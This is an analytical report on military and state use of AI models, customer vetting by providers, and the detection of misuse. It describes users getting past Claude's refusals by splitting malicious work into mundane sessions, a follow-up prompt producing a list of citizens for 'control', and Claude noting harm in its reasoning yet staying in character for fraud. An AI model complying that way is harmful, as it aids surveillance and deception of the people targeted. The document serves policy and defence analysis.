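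Outside hacking, the gap depends on the task. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall abilities similar to those of a closed model about six months older. In Anthropic's test of locating people from their tweets, GLM-5.2's median error was 31.0 kilometres, nearly the same as Claude Sonnet 5's and about 11 kilometres larger than the best model's. In the drone tests, Kimi K3 came fairly close to the best models at dropping a weight on a stationary target, but its code hardly ever steered a drone into a vehicle.

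A hosted model is therefore perhaps half a year ahead of what its user could run alone. That lead matters a lot to a team attacking networks whose owners are using the newest models to help patch them, but much less to a missile programme that will take a decade and can wait for the next free model.

Even that overstates the lead for a foreign army, since the testers switched off the closed models' safeguards and OpenAI offers GPT-6 Sol Daybreak only through a restricted programme. GLM-5.3 refused none of the attacks in Irregular's tests. For a task that a provider forbids, an open-weight model half a year behind may well be more useful than a better model that refuses it. Hosted models keep their full advantage in work that looks ordinary, such as translation, summaries and most programming.

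In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026), Tom Uren argues that open-weight models have advanced so far that the dispute over who may use Anthropic's most powerful hacking model no longer matters. Any fixed level of ability does become freely available within months, but that delay has some value. Mythos Preview went first to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before comparable models were widely available, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). Fasano and colleagues work with Anthropic, which chose to release the model this way, but if defenders fix a flaw in May, an attacker can't use it in September on computers that have received the update.

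Earlier open-weight models remain available, but developers may not keep releasing new ones on the same terms. Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro and removed material about hacking from its training. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* gives the company's own scores on an internal test, 81.0% for the released model and 90.5% for a version without the changes. The reduction is modest, and K3.1 Pro still did better than Kimi K3.

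### What calls can't supply

A model can speed up only the part of a project that is reading, writing and programming. If software is a fifth of the work on a missile, and each part has to wait for the one before, a model that wrote all the software instantly would shorten the programme by a fifth. If four fifths of an intelligence desk's work is reading and drafting, a model that did all of that instantly could in principle let the desk produce up to five times as much. This is probably why the most complete results in Anthropic's cases are dossiers, surveillance software and stolen files rather than weapons. Anthropic expects shortages of material and equipment to hold back many users, and leaves open whether AI will also help them with those shortages.

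Data and sensors also limit the desk. Once a model has worked through every public photograph of a port, more calls only redescribe the same photographs. Improving the analysis then requires new information from satellites, aircraft or informants, and large armed forces have the most of these.

Relying on the model may deprive the staff who check its answers of the practice they need. An officer learns to recognise a doubtful ship report partly by writing many such reports. If the model writes them all, after a few years the unit might have nobody able to check them. No published study measures this in an armed force, so it is only a plausible worry.

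A delay of 200 milliseconds could decide whether a strike succeeds, as Gupta warns, but only for some uses. A drone flying at 30 metres a second covers six metres in that time, enough to miss a vehicle, so its steering software has to run on board. Staff choosing targets for the following day would not notice a delay of a minute.

Maintaining secrecy is a more general problem, and it gets harder with every call. One question about the radar on a foreign destroyer reveals little, but 500 questions about the same class of ship reveal at least an interest in it, and perhaps a plan. Woodward and Rogoyski borrow two terms from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who studied how states exploit their position at the centre of global networks. Such a state can cut others off (the chokepoint effect) or watch what passes through (the panopticon effect). An army that uses a hosted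 model is exposed to both. Running an open-weight model privately avoids the panopticon effect entirely, because no data returns to the developer.

A cut-off can last for weeks, as the US order of June 2026 showed. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the order came on 12 June, and foreign customers regained the more widely used of the two models on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. Companies that used the models in their daily work had to stop partway through it, which for most was an expensive nuisance. An army that relied on the model to translate intercepted messages, and had no second model ready, would have been unable to read new messages quickly for those 19 days, but any software it had already written with the model would still have been available.

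### Power in the hands of small groups

In this debate, "concentration" means either that a small group can do work that once required a large staff or that a few companies and governments decide who may use the best models.

The usual argument for worrying about small groups is that a shortage of skilled labour kept many people from doing harm on a large scale. A less obvious argument is that staff can object to their work, slow it down or tell a journalist about it. The reports about Israeli recordings in a Dutch data centre relied on 11 sources inside Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. A surveillance unit that replaces 100 analysts with a model and five operators has far fewer people who might talk.

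*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a study for the research organisation Forethought, takes this argument to its extreme. Anyone who seizes power by force has so far needed soldiers and officials to follow orders, and their refusal has stopped some attempts. The study argues that AI systems able to replace those people would remove this check. It mostly concerns future systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials as well as analysts.

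The danger from small groups using today's hosted models is probably smaller. The operators still have to check the answers, and five people can check only so many. Five people also can't hold a capital city. A group that replaces staff with a hosted model has fewer members who might report it, but the model's provider may keep a record of every request. Anthropic discovered the cell in Yemen and the police users in China through such records. A group that runs an open-weight model itself leaves no records with a provider, but it has to accept a somewhat weaker model and find the machines to run it.

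States probably gain more than small groups in absolute terms, because they have the sensors, data and staff needed to use a model's answers. A secret police force that already holds millions of phone records gains more from low-cost analysis than a militia with a few hundred photographs. The militia's gain may still be more dangerous to its neighbours if it crosses a threshold, such as having rockets accurate enough to hit their targets.

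### Power in the hands of providers and host states

Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced models. They also report that keeping up with the best models costs 2 to 3.5 times as much each year as the year before. At that rate, the annual cost after three years is 8 to 43 times as high, which few governments could afford. India is a large country with a national AI programme, yet Gupta reports that 90% of its AI compute runs on American servers and that all of the programme's more than 38,000 graphics processors are foreign.

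A state in this position depends on decisions it can't influence. After the June order, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. China could also cut off access to its companies' future models, and states that rely on Chinese open-weight models as a backup in case Washington cuts them off would then have only the copies they already hold.

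However, control over a technology tends to weaken when its owner uses it. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the United States kept the ability to deny satellite navigation to others in a crisis, and that Europe, Russia and China built or revived their own systems at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Strong encryption is an even better precedent for open-weight models. The US government restricted its export in the 1990s but had largely given up by 2000, because the knowledge spread through publications and free software. Competition between providers also helps some customers. When the Pentagon broke with Anthropic in March 2026, OpenAI took its place within hours, according to Gupta. But the Pentagon is an unusually attractive customer, and a US government order can bind every American provider at once.

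These comparisons suggest that a producing state can use its control effectively a few times against unprepared countries, but less effectively after that. The comparisons are imperfect because a country could build a navigation system once and then maintain it, whereas a leading AI model falls behind within months, so a country that wants its own has to keep paying to develop new ones. Most countries will probably settle for running open-weight models on their own machines and buying the best hosted models for work they can do without.

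The argument about coups also seems strongest when the plotter controls the provider. An outsider who plans to seize power with a hosted model has to hope the provider doesn't notice. The head of a leading AI company, or of the government that controls it, could use models that nobody else has, with the safeguards off and no outside provider to cut the service. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar treat this exclusive access as one of the main risks. They recommend sharing the most powerful capabilities among several independent parties and setting rules that stop models from assisting a coup. Courts, legislatures, employees and rival companies would still stand in the way, and the study describes no attempt that has used AI like this.

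Sharing access to a model makes exclusive control less likely, but it also gives more people the means to misuse it. Releasing the weights increases both effects the most, because the provider can no longer cut off access and the cell in Yemen gets a model that no one can ban it from using. A provider that keeps the weights private can block the cell, but its government can use the same power to cut off an ally. For hosted models, much depends on who may cut off access and whether anyone can review the decision, as a US court did when it temporarily blocked the government's action against Anthropic.

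## Checking who is calling

A provider that wants to keep a foreign army off its models can only refuse or close accounts, so it has to work out who is behind each account. It first checks where the connection comes from, then whether the phone number and payment card work, then who owns the company and who the applicant is. For the models that are best at hacking, it also checks what security work the applicant does. Most customers probably go through only the first two checks.

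### Location

Anthropic sells its services only in countries on a list it publishes. RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, reports that the countries left out include China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. OpenAI's products are also unavailable in China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

To enforce such a list, a provider can look up the customer's network address in a table that matches addresses to countries. The result shows where the last computer on the route seems to be, but the customer may be somewhere else. It also doesn't show the customer's nationality. In June 2026, Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users from domestic ones.

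Some customers are software companies, and the provider may never see the addresses of their users. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require customers and their users to use Claude only in line with the list of supported regions. A Berlin firm that builds a translation app on Claude therefore has to keep users in Tehran from using the app, and Anthropic relies on the firm to do it.

A country block costs little to run and stops anyone who won't put much effort into getting around it. That includes most civilians in the blocked country, but not an intelligence service.

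### A phone number and a card

Entering a code sent to a phone shows that the applicant can receive messages at that number, and a successful payment shows that a bank accepted the card. Phone companies and banks in many countries have to record their customers' names, so one of them may already have checked an identity document. But the AI provider normally learns only that the code was correct and the payment went through.

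These checks mainly make accounts more expensive. If they added $10 to the cost of opening each account, the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February 2026 would have cost an extra $240,000, but a weapons cell that needs two accounts would pay only $20 more. The real increase may be small, because people can buy what they need to pass the checks. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, a summary of research by ChinaTalk, describes businesses that supply phone numbers, false credentials and ready-made accounts in bulk.

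### Who owns the company

Anthropic's ownership rule of September 2025 bars any organisation whose ownership structure puts it under control from an unsupported region. This is broader than the 50% figure that most reports quote, because Anthropic gives majority ownership as one example of such control. A Chinese company that owns 45% of a firm may still control it if hundreds of small investors own the rest.

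The text is less clear about chains of companies. If a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a firm in Malaysia, multiplying the shares gives the Chinese company 36% of the Malaysian firm. If each majority stake counts as control, the Chinese company controls the whole firm. Anthropic doesn't say which method it uses, though its general wording about control would probably cover the Malaysian firm either way.

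The rule also applies to customers who reach Claude through another company's cloud, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. The Decoder expected the rule to affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how the company finds out who owns a customer. Some countries publish the names of a company's owners, while others keep them secret or record only the direct owners. The rule also depends on the customer using its real name. Alibaba's largest known campaign against Claude, with 151 million calls, began about eight months after the rule took effect. The rule didn't keep Alibaba out, but it gave Anthropic clear grounds to ban the accounts once the company had connected them to Alibaba.

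Even accurate ownership records don't show whom a company works for. A consultancy with no Chinese shareholders could have the Chinese army as its main client.

OpenAI addresses this more directly with a rule about purpose. The usage policies it introduced in October 2025 bar national security and intelligence uses unless the company has reviewed and approved them. If an army applies under its own name, OpenAI can decide whether to approve the use. OpenAI would notice the consultancy only if it described the work honestly or if its requests revealed what the work was for.

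### A passport and a selfie

An identity check ties an account to a person. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company is introducing such checks for "a few use cases", including access to certain capabilities and routine checks on accounts. The customer shows an original passport, driving licence or national identity card to the camera and may also have to take a live selfie. A company called Persona carries out the check, which usually takes under five minutes.

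Passing the identity check shows that somebody with an acceptable document was present that day. It doesn't establish who uses the account afterwards. The grey-market summary mentions that the trade exploits some people for their biometric data, so a real face and passport can belong to somebody who will never send a request.

In April 2025, OpenAI announced that organisations would have to verify their identity to use its newest models through the API. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected that developers would have to show photo identification from a permitted country and prove that they belonged to the organisation. Forrester thought one aim was to tie each developer to a single organisation. That would make large campaigns harder, because somebody who wanted 1,000 verified organisations would need about 1,000 people willing to show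 their documents.

In IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025), the analyst Avivah Litan pointed out that OpenAI's check verifies only the organisation, not each user. A firm with 500 engineers might therefore have only one who has shown OpenAI a passport.

In a full know-your-customer check, the provider can look up a customer firm's owners in registers, where these exist. The provider has to take the customer's word for what the model is for unless it asks for evidence, which it seldom does for ordinary accounts.

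### Vetted access to hacking skills

The strictest checks apply to customers who want help that the standard safeguards would block, such as writing code to exploit a flaw. Defenders need this help too, because they have to test whether an attack on their own network would work. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI built programmes that relax some safeguards for approved customers. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October, and OpenAI's current help page for its programme, Daybreak.

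| Tier | Who it is for | Main requirements | What the customer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business check, description of the work | Help with malware analysis and confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Evidence of professional testing, background checks on staff | Help with authorised break-ins and attack tools |
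| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | In-depth review together with the US government | Help with testing power grids, flight systems and bank transfers |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | For individuals, an identity check, a paid plan and a physical security key | Fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Approval of the organisation | Fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra, and a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber |

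OpenAI's most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval even within Daybreak Red and accepts requests only from network addresses that the customer has registered.

Anthropic asks for the strongest evidence at the Red Team level. A testing firm can cite membership of a recognised industry body, a professional accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without any of these must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply a recent report or client reference. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, such as a public register. A newly created front company would struggle to meet these conditions, though a state could set one up a few years ahead or take over a real firm.

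Other conditions rely on the applicant's word. Organisations attest that they use strong logins, replace their API keys every seven days and, above the lowest tier, run background checks on their staff. OpenAI makes an organisation's answers and attestations part of the contract, so a false answer is a breach. A breach matters to a company with assets and a reputation, but very little to a foreign intelligence service.

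Since 1 October, OpenAI has required individuals to sign in with a physical key, which makes it harder to take over an approved person's account with a stolen password. The approved person can still lend the key to a colleague. Short-lived API keys give similar protection against theft, because a stolen one soon stops working. Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived API keys at the Defense level on 15 December.

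Government testing teams can apply for Red Team Access, but they must name the team and its leader, give its approximate size and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test. An army in a supported country could presumably use this route openly. For the top tier, its application would also go to the US government, which would learn what the army wanted to test and have a say in whether to allow it.

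Vetting customers doesn't guarantee that only they will use the model. In April 2026, when about 40 organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic was investigating claims that unauthorised users had accessed it, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*.

### The customer behind the customer

All these checks apply to the account holder, who may be only an intermediary. When a reseller forwards somebody's request, the provider sees the reseller's address, card and identity documents. If 500 people share the account, their requests all appear to come from one customer, and a request about missile guidance is mixed in with homework and shopping lists. Banning the account cuts off all 500 people until the reseller moves them to another account.

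Many intermediaries are legitimate. Cloud companies, for example, sell access to other companies' models under contract and know their own customers. But the advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI says that some aggregators, which offer many models through one service, automatically hide details about their users. It also describes a grey market of "transfer stations", which pass on requests from places where the provider doesn't sell. The agencies add that Chinese AI companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers.

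Nobody has published a reliable figure for the size of this market. The three agencies say only that the six Chinese companies' exchanges number in the "millions". That figure is loose, since the counts Anthropic published in September add up to about 190 million calls. The agencies' figure also covers those companies' distillation by every route, not the whole trade in access.

According to ASIS International, a congressional report of April 2026 found that the top listings for Claude on the Chinese shopping site Taobao showed 50,000 transactions and 7,000 repeat purchases. Investigators also found two public collections of relay software that people had copied and modified about 11,000 times. The number of users can't be worked out from either figure, because one transaction could buy a day's access or a year's, sellers can inflate their sales, and a copy of the software may serve thousands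 of people or none. ASIS International credits the report to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, but it appears to be the same report that The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* attributes to the House China committee.

Low prices suggest that supply is plentiful. According to the grey-market summary, Claude access sells for as little as 10% of the normal price, although ChinaTalk relied largely on interviews and some claims remain unverified. Part of the discount comes from fraud, including stolen cards, and part from selling a worse product than advertised. Researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, bought access to what a reseller called Gemini 2.5. It answered 37% of multiple-choice medical questions correctly, compared with 84% for Gemini 2.5 bought from Google. Guessing alone would have scored 20 to 25% if each question had four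 or five options.

An army also has reason to be wary of resellers because some record their customers' requests and sell the logs. A unit that sent its source code through a reseller would expose it to the American provider, the reseller and whoever bought the logs. Resellers are much more useful for collecting answers to harmless questions, as in distillation, than for secret work.

Anthropic tries to keep intermediaries in its programme for vetted users from passing on the model's hacking skills. A security firm needs separate approval to use these skills for clients. It may deliver finished work that its own staff have reviewed, or sell a defensive product whose users can't direct the model. Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let customers write their own requests. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that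 the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access to the model. Someone who receives only repaired code can't ask the model for an attack.

### Washington's unfinished rule

The checks described so far are company policies. The US government has tried since 2021 to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers, and has produced a detailed proposal but apparently no final rule.

On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks. President Biden added a second order, on AI, in October 2023. On 29 January 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security published *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule to carry out both orders.

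Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers*, a law firm's summary, describes the proposed rule's two main duties. US cloud companies would have to run a customer identification programme for foreign customers and report dealings with foreigners that could result in a large AI model with abilities useful for malicious hacking. They would also be responsible for their foreign resellers.

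The rule probably would not cover an ordinary call to a hosted model. It applies to services that provide basic computing resources on which customers can run software they choose. A team that rents chips clearly uses such a service. A customer who only sends questions to Claude doesn't run her own software on Anthropic's machines, although whether the rule applies is less clear when a provider also lets customers run programs there. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* argues that the rule reaches beyond cloud companies, but VOVE ID sells identity checks and would gain from a broad reading.

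The rule would also not cover much of the grey market, because it defines a foreign reseller as one with a formal business relationship with the US company. A transfer station that runs on fraudulent accounts has no such relationship.

Officials hoped to finish the rule by the end of 2024, according to Lawfare. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security* reports that Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the reporting duty, but the identity checks rest mainly on an order Trump himself issued in 2021. In March 2025, AGORA's database of AI laws still listed the rule as proposed, under the title *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. VOVE ID wrote in 2026 as if a final version were still to come.

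The US government has since tried other approaches. A 2026 order on AI includes a voluntary framework for access to advanced models. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled technology over a network. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), and sent it to the Senate. In November WilmerHale noted that the bill had not become law. If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

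The data-centre rule of November 2026 can apply to customers' customers, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out, but a person who pays for a chat account by credit card is far below its threshold.

### What the checks cost honest customers

Identity checks create records that can leak. Persona holds the documents and selfies for Anthropic. Anthropic says it doesn't copy them or train models on them, but can view them when needed, for example to review an appeal. A newer version of the page, Anthropic's *Identity verification*, refers to "fraud prevention partners", so other companies may also handle some of the data. The chat service Discord apologised for not explaining to users a test of age checks involving Persona, and then dropped the plan, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*.

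The risk grows when a company keeps both a customer's identity and her questions, because anyone who obtains the records can see who asked what. Anthropic requires most participants in its vetted programme to accept data retention, which is probably tolerable for a penetration tester. A lawyer who defends dissidents would have more to fear from a broad rule requiring identity checks for ordinary accounts.

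*A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, opposes such a rule. It argues that regulators can't cleanly separate dangerous security work from routine work, so they would burden both and drive some people out of the field. It recommends first trying heavier penalties, better enforcement and stronger computer security. The objection about routine work is sound, but heavier penalties would do little against a foreign intelligence officer whose own government protects him. The paper accepts that checks may make sense for early access to the most advanced systems.

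Simple arithmetic supports that exception. Suppose a provider has a million business customers, of which 100 are fronts for foreign armies, and a check that catches 80% of fronts but wrongly rejects 1% of honest firms. The check would stop 80 fronts and turn away about 10,000 honest firms, or 125 for each front stopped. If the same check covered 1,000 applicants for a hacking model, including 10 fronts, it would stop eight fronts and wrongly reject about ten honest firms. These numbers are invented, but strict checks do less damage when there are fewer applicants and a larger share of them are fronts.

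Some honest firms are more likely than others to fail these checks. Anthropic accepts identity documents from most countries, but not temporary paper or digital ones. Small testing firms in poorer countries are less likely to have accreditations, certified staff or an extra security key. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak everywhere, and its support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the reasons for it. Providers also make mistakes. OpenAI removed some Daybreak Blue users' access after finding a fault in its verification process, and they had to apply again with no guarantee of approval.

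People in blocked countries can't apply for access. Chinese banks and energy companies run the same software in which Mythos found flaws but had no access to the model, according to a New York Times report quoted by ASIS International. A flaw in a hospital's network in Tehran or Shanghai endangers patients whatever their government does. Defenders in these countries can use open-weight models instead, and attackers without an account would do the same.

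Providers also lose money. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times the ownership rule would cost the company revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars". Demand from the blocked customers remains, and Free Malaysia Today says the absence of American products has spurred the growth of Chinese models, including Alibaba's.

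A carefully prepared front company can pass every check. It has a real registration, a plausible line of business, an office in a supported country and a director with a genuine passport, and it pays its bills. Preparing one takes money and months of work, which rules out most criminals and small militias but not a state. The provider usually has to notice something in the company's requests to expose it. It can then look for other fronts that share the names, faces and payment records it collected during the checks.

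## Detecting military use and limiting what a model returns

A front company with genuine papers still has to tell the model what it wants. Providers train models to refuse some requests and use classifiers to block others. They also employ investigators, who examine an account's activity over weeks and compare it with other accounts. If they find a forbidden use, the provider can ban the user and warn governments or other companies.

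### Refusals and classifiers

Refusals work best against users who say openly what they are doing. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but refused less consistently when the developer split the work into harmless-looking web programming tasks across smaller sessions. Claude also refused to write a report for one of the Chinese police and security users, but a further prompt produced guidance that named ten citizens for "control".

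A model can also notice harm without refusing. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks for dating apps that passed them off as messages from real people. The operator's instructions read like ordinary role-play, so the fraud was not visible within a conversation. In a few sampled exchanges, Claude mentioned the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

A classifier is separate from the model, so the provider can change it without retraining the model. Scoring the answer as well as the request helps when the request reveals little, such as when a user attaches a code file and asks only for a fix.

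After finding its weapons cases, Anthropic launched new classifiers to detect and block work on high-yield explosives and weapons development. Anthropic admits that they will be imperfect, because the same engineering has civilian uses, and argues that it is better to start with something and improve it. That is reasonable, but the company gives no error rates, so outsiders can't judge how well the classifiers work. In Vals AI's November tests, no automatic filter blocked a request to mark military targets in pictures. Marking targets is military work but not weapons development, so Anthropic may not have built its classifiers to detect it.

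What classifiers can do is easiest to see in biology, because Anthropic has used them there longer. A researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. All the messages went to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the company's weakest models, because classifiers on the stronger ones block such work. Anthropic judges that the researcher got mostly clerical help.

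Another user spent about an hour with the much stronger Opus 5 and drafted a whole grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. The classifiers didn't block it because the project aimed to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it. Anthropic concludes that classifiers can't reliably identify intent in such technical fields, and that it is safe to offer the strongest biological abilities only to vetted users.

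### When every request looks ordinary

Someone who builds a guided rocket needs code that keeps a vehicle steady in wind, estimates its position from noisy sensors, and steers it towards an object in a camera image. A company that inspects wind turbines by drone needs code for the same tasks. The difference may show only when the user later asks about a range or speed that no inspection drone needs.

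Anthropic reports that the users in its weapons cases split their work across many sessions to hide its overall purpose. The Russian buyer of restricted goods was especially hard to spot because each request was, in Anthropic's words, "individually mundane", and the evidence in such cases is in the requests taken together.

Some invented numbers show how much a series can add. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to a weapons programme, and each request in a series is 1.2 times as likely to come from such a programme as from an ordinary engineer. Each request then multiplies the odds by 1.2, so after *n* requests

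odds of a weapons programme ≈ (1 / 100,000) × 1.2ⁿ

After ten requests, the odds of military use are only about 6 in 100,000. After 64, they are slightly better than even. But if the user spreads the 64 requests evenly over eight accounts that the provider can't connect, the odds for each account are about 4 in 100,000, and none of them stands out. The odds stay just as low if the provider deletes its records after every eight requests.

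The formula assumes that every request adds new evidence. Ten questions about the same autopilot mostly repeat one another, so a real provider would need more requests than the formula gives.

### What the provider has to store

To see a series of requests, the provider has to keep the text of each request and answer, along with the time and the account. To connect accounts to each other, it also needs network addresses, payment details and perhaps the identity documents it collected when the accounts were opened.

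Storage is cheap. If a provider handles a billion calls a day and each takes up 10 kilobytes, 30 days of text comes to

10⁹ × 10⁴ bytes × 30 = 3 × 10¹⁴ bytes, or 300 terabytes

which is less than 3% of what Israel's military reportedly kept in the Netherlands. Agents often resend long documents with each call, so the real figure could be many times higher and still be affordable for a large company.

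The main drawback of storing this text is the risk to privacy. It includes source code, medical questions, legal drafts and the work of foreign governments. A hacker can steal it, and a court or security agency in the host state can demand it. A provider that deletes everything after each answer protects its customers from both, but it can judge only one request at a time.

Anthropic keeps conversations with its strongest models for 30 days, which is a compromise. That is long enough to reveal an intrusion that lasts a week, but investigators looking at a two-year missile project would see only its latest month. A provider could delete the text sooner and keep only a risk score for each request. That would expose less about customers, but if the scores suggested a weapons programme, nobody could reread the conversations to check, and an innocent customer would have no record to clear their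 name.

Some business customers have agreements that the provider will store none of their text. The platform behind the chikungunya grant application used such a service to hide its content. After Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners with the same arrangement. Anthropic now considers it necessary to retain some text to give safe access to its models in biology. But some customers, such as law firms, have good reasons to want their text deleted, and a provider that keeps no text can't easily distinguish them from a weapons laboratory.

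An account's history may also include requests from more than one person. A French-speaking hacktivist used stolen API keys for a month to run a campaign against European political parties, and the hacktivist's traffic was mixed with that of the keys' owners. A provider that judged those accounts by their requests alone would have blamed the owners for the campaign.

### A thousand military accounts among 100 million

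As with identity checks, even a very good detector makes mostly false accusations when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a provider has 100 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to armed forces or groups that work for them. Its detector catches 99% of the military accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

military accounts flagged: 1,000 × 0.99 = 990

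innocent accounts flagged: 99,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

share of flags that are right: 990 / (990 + 100,000) ≈ 0.98%

More than 99% of flagged customers have not used the model for military purposes. If each flag takes an investigator a day, the provider needs about 460 investigators to review them all in a year.

A second review can make this manageable. The table shows two versions that both keep 95% of the military accounts flagged but differ in how many innocent accounts they fail to clear.

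| Stage | Military accounts left | Innocent accounts left | Share that is military |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% |
| After the detector | 990 | 100,000 | 1% |
| After a review that fails to clear 1% of innocent accounts | 940 | 1,000 | 48% |
| After a review that fails to clear 30% of innocent accounts | 940 | 30,000 | 3% |

With the better review, nine investigators could examine every account that is left. A provider might get only the weaker review if it ran a similar classifier on the same text, because a haulage company wrongly flagged by the first classifier would probably be flagged by the second. A review adds more when it uses different evidence, such as company registers, payment records or hours of activity. Even the better review leaves more innocent accounts than military ones, so a provider that banned all the remaining accounts would cut off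 about 1,000 innocent customers.

A classifier that scores single requests has a harder task still. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of requests and an honest engineer sends 1,000 a month, the chance that it flags her at least once is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

if the errors are independent. One flag is therefore a good reason to block an answer or look more closely, but a poor reason to close an account.

Guru and colleagues follow this approach at Anthropic. Their risk score combines an account's activity in the chat window, the API and Claude Code with classifier results and outside intelligence. The number of techniques proved a weak guide to risk, so the team is developing signals of how a user chains steps together, for example in long attacks that run without a human. On its most capable models, Anthropic also blocks clearly prohibited requests, such as those for ransomware, as they arrive.

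### How Anthropic found its users

Anthropic's September report describes several ways in which cases came to light.

| What drew attention | Case | What Anthropic did or learned |
|---|---|---|
| Internal investigations into suspected weapons work | The cell in Yemen, the Russian drone-swarm team and two Chinese weapons cases | Banned the accounts it could link to each group |
| A classifier's block | The chikungunya grant application | Found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in blocked countries |
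| A tip from outside researchers | A Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic | Removed the account and built automatic detection for similar ones |
| A tip from OpenAI | Fake grassroots political posts in Kenya | Removed the account and built similar detection |
| A search of 30 days' activity linked to hostile states' institutions | About 35 research projects | Found mostly ordinary civilian science, some with possible military uses |

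The chikungunya case shows how the layers can support each other. The classifier had already blocked all the exchanges about the application, but Anthropic's investigators looked further because a military institute was to do the work, and they found the platform behind the request.

The weapons cases are less informative, because readers can't tell from the phrase "internal investigations" what prompted Anthropic to look. A classifier may have flagged a request, or an analyst may have searched for missile terms. Without knowing which, readers can't judge whether the same methods would find another cell. The Russian team began its drone work in mid-May 2026, and the report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted by August, so Anthropic took at most about three and a half months to disrupt that work.

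Comparing accounts provided further evidence in several cases. Anthropic saw the same commercial VPN exit, a server that hides where traffic comes from, in two of its three Chinese police and security cases. It also connected a second group of accounts to the Chinese public opinion monitor through shared infrastructure. A shared VPN server does not prove that accounts are connected, since thousands of unrelated people can use it. Resellers make comparison harder because they mix their customers' requests. One network that Anthropic described in February ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

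### Bans and warnings

When Anthropic says it disrupted a weapons operation, it means that it banned every account it could link to the user. The users often come back. The operator of the chikungunya platform regained access within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. The operator also changed the platform so that biology requests Claude would refuse went to other companies' more permissive models.

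Banning an account early stops the help sooner, but waiting gives investigators time to find the user's other accounts. With reseller networks, Anthropic tries to work out which organisation is behind the traffic before it acts, instead of banning accounts one by one. This makes sense for distillation, where another day of access adds a little to a very large collection of model outputs, but waiting is harder to justify when a group is about to test a rocket.

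Anthropic also told other AI companies about the chikungunya platform and gave information about several of the military cases to governments it doesn't name. A warning can lead to action that a provider can't take, such as stopping a shipment of parts. Sharing information also means that a foreign customer's text may reach an intelligence service without the customer knowing, which is serious if the suspicion was wrong.

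### Washington's advice: better detection

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that US AI companies improve their detection of suspicious use, alter their models' answers when they suspect copying, and share intelligence. The advice concerns distillation, but a provider could apply much of it to military users.

The agencies want providers to watch for subscriptions with as much traffic as a large company and for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limit. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists other signs, including continuous use, groups of accounts that act together, and sudden changes in identifying data. Honest customers also produce some of these signs. A customer service program runs all night, and a company that has just finished testing its software may go from almost no calls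 to its limit in a day.

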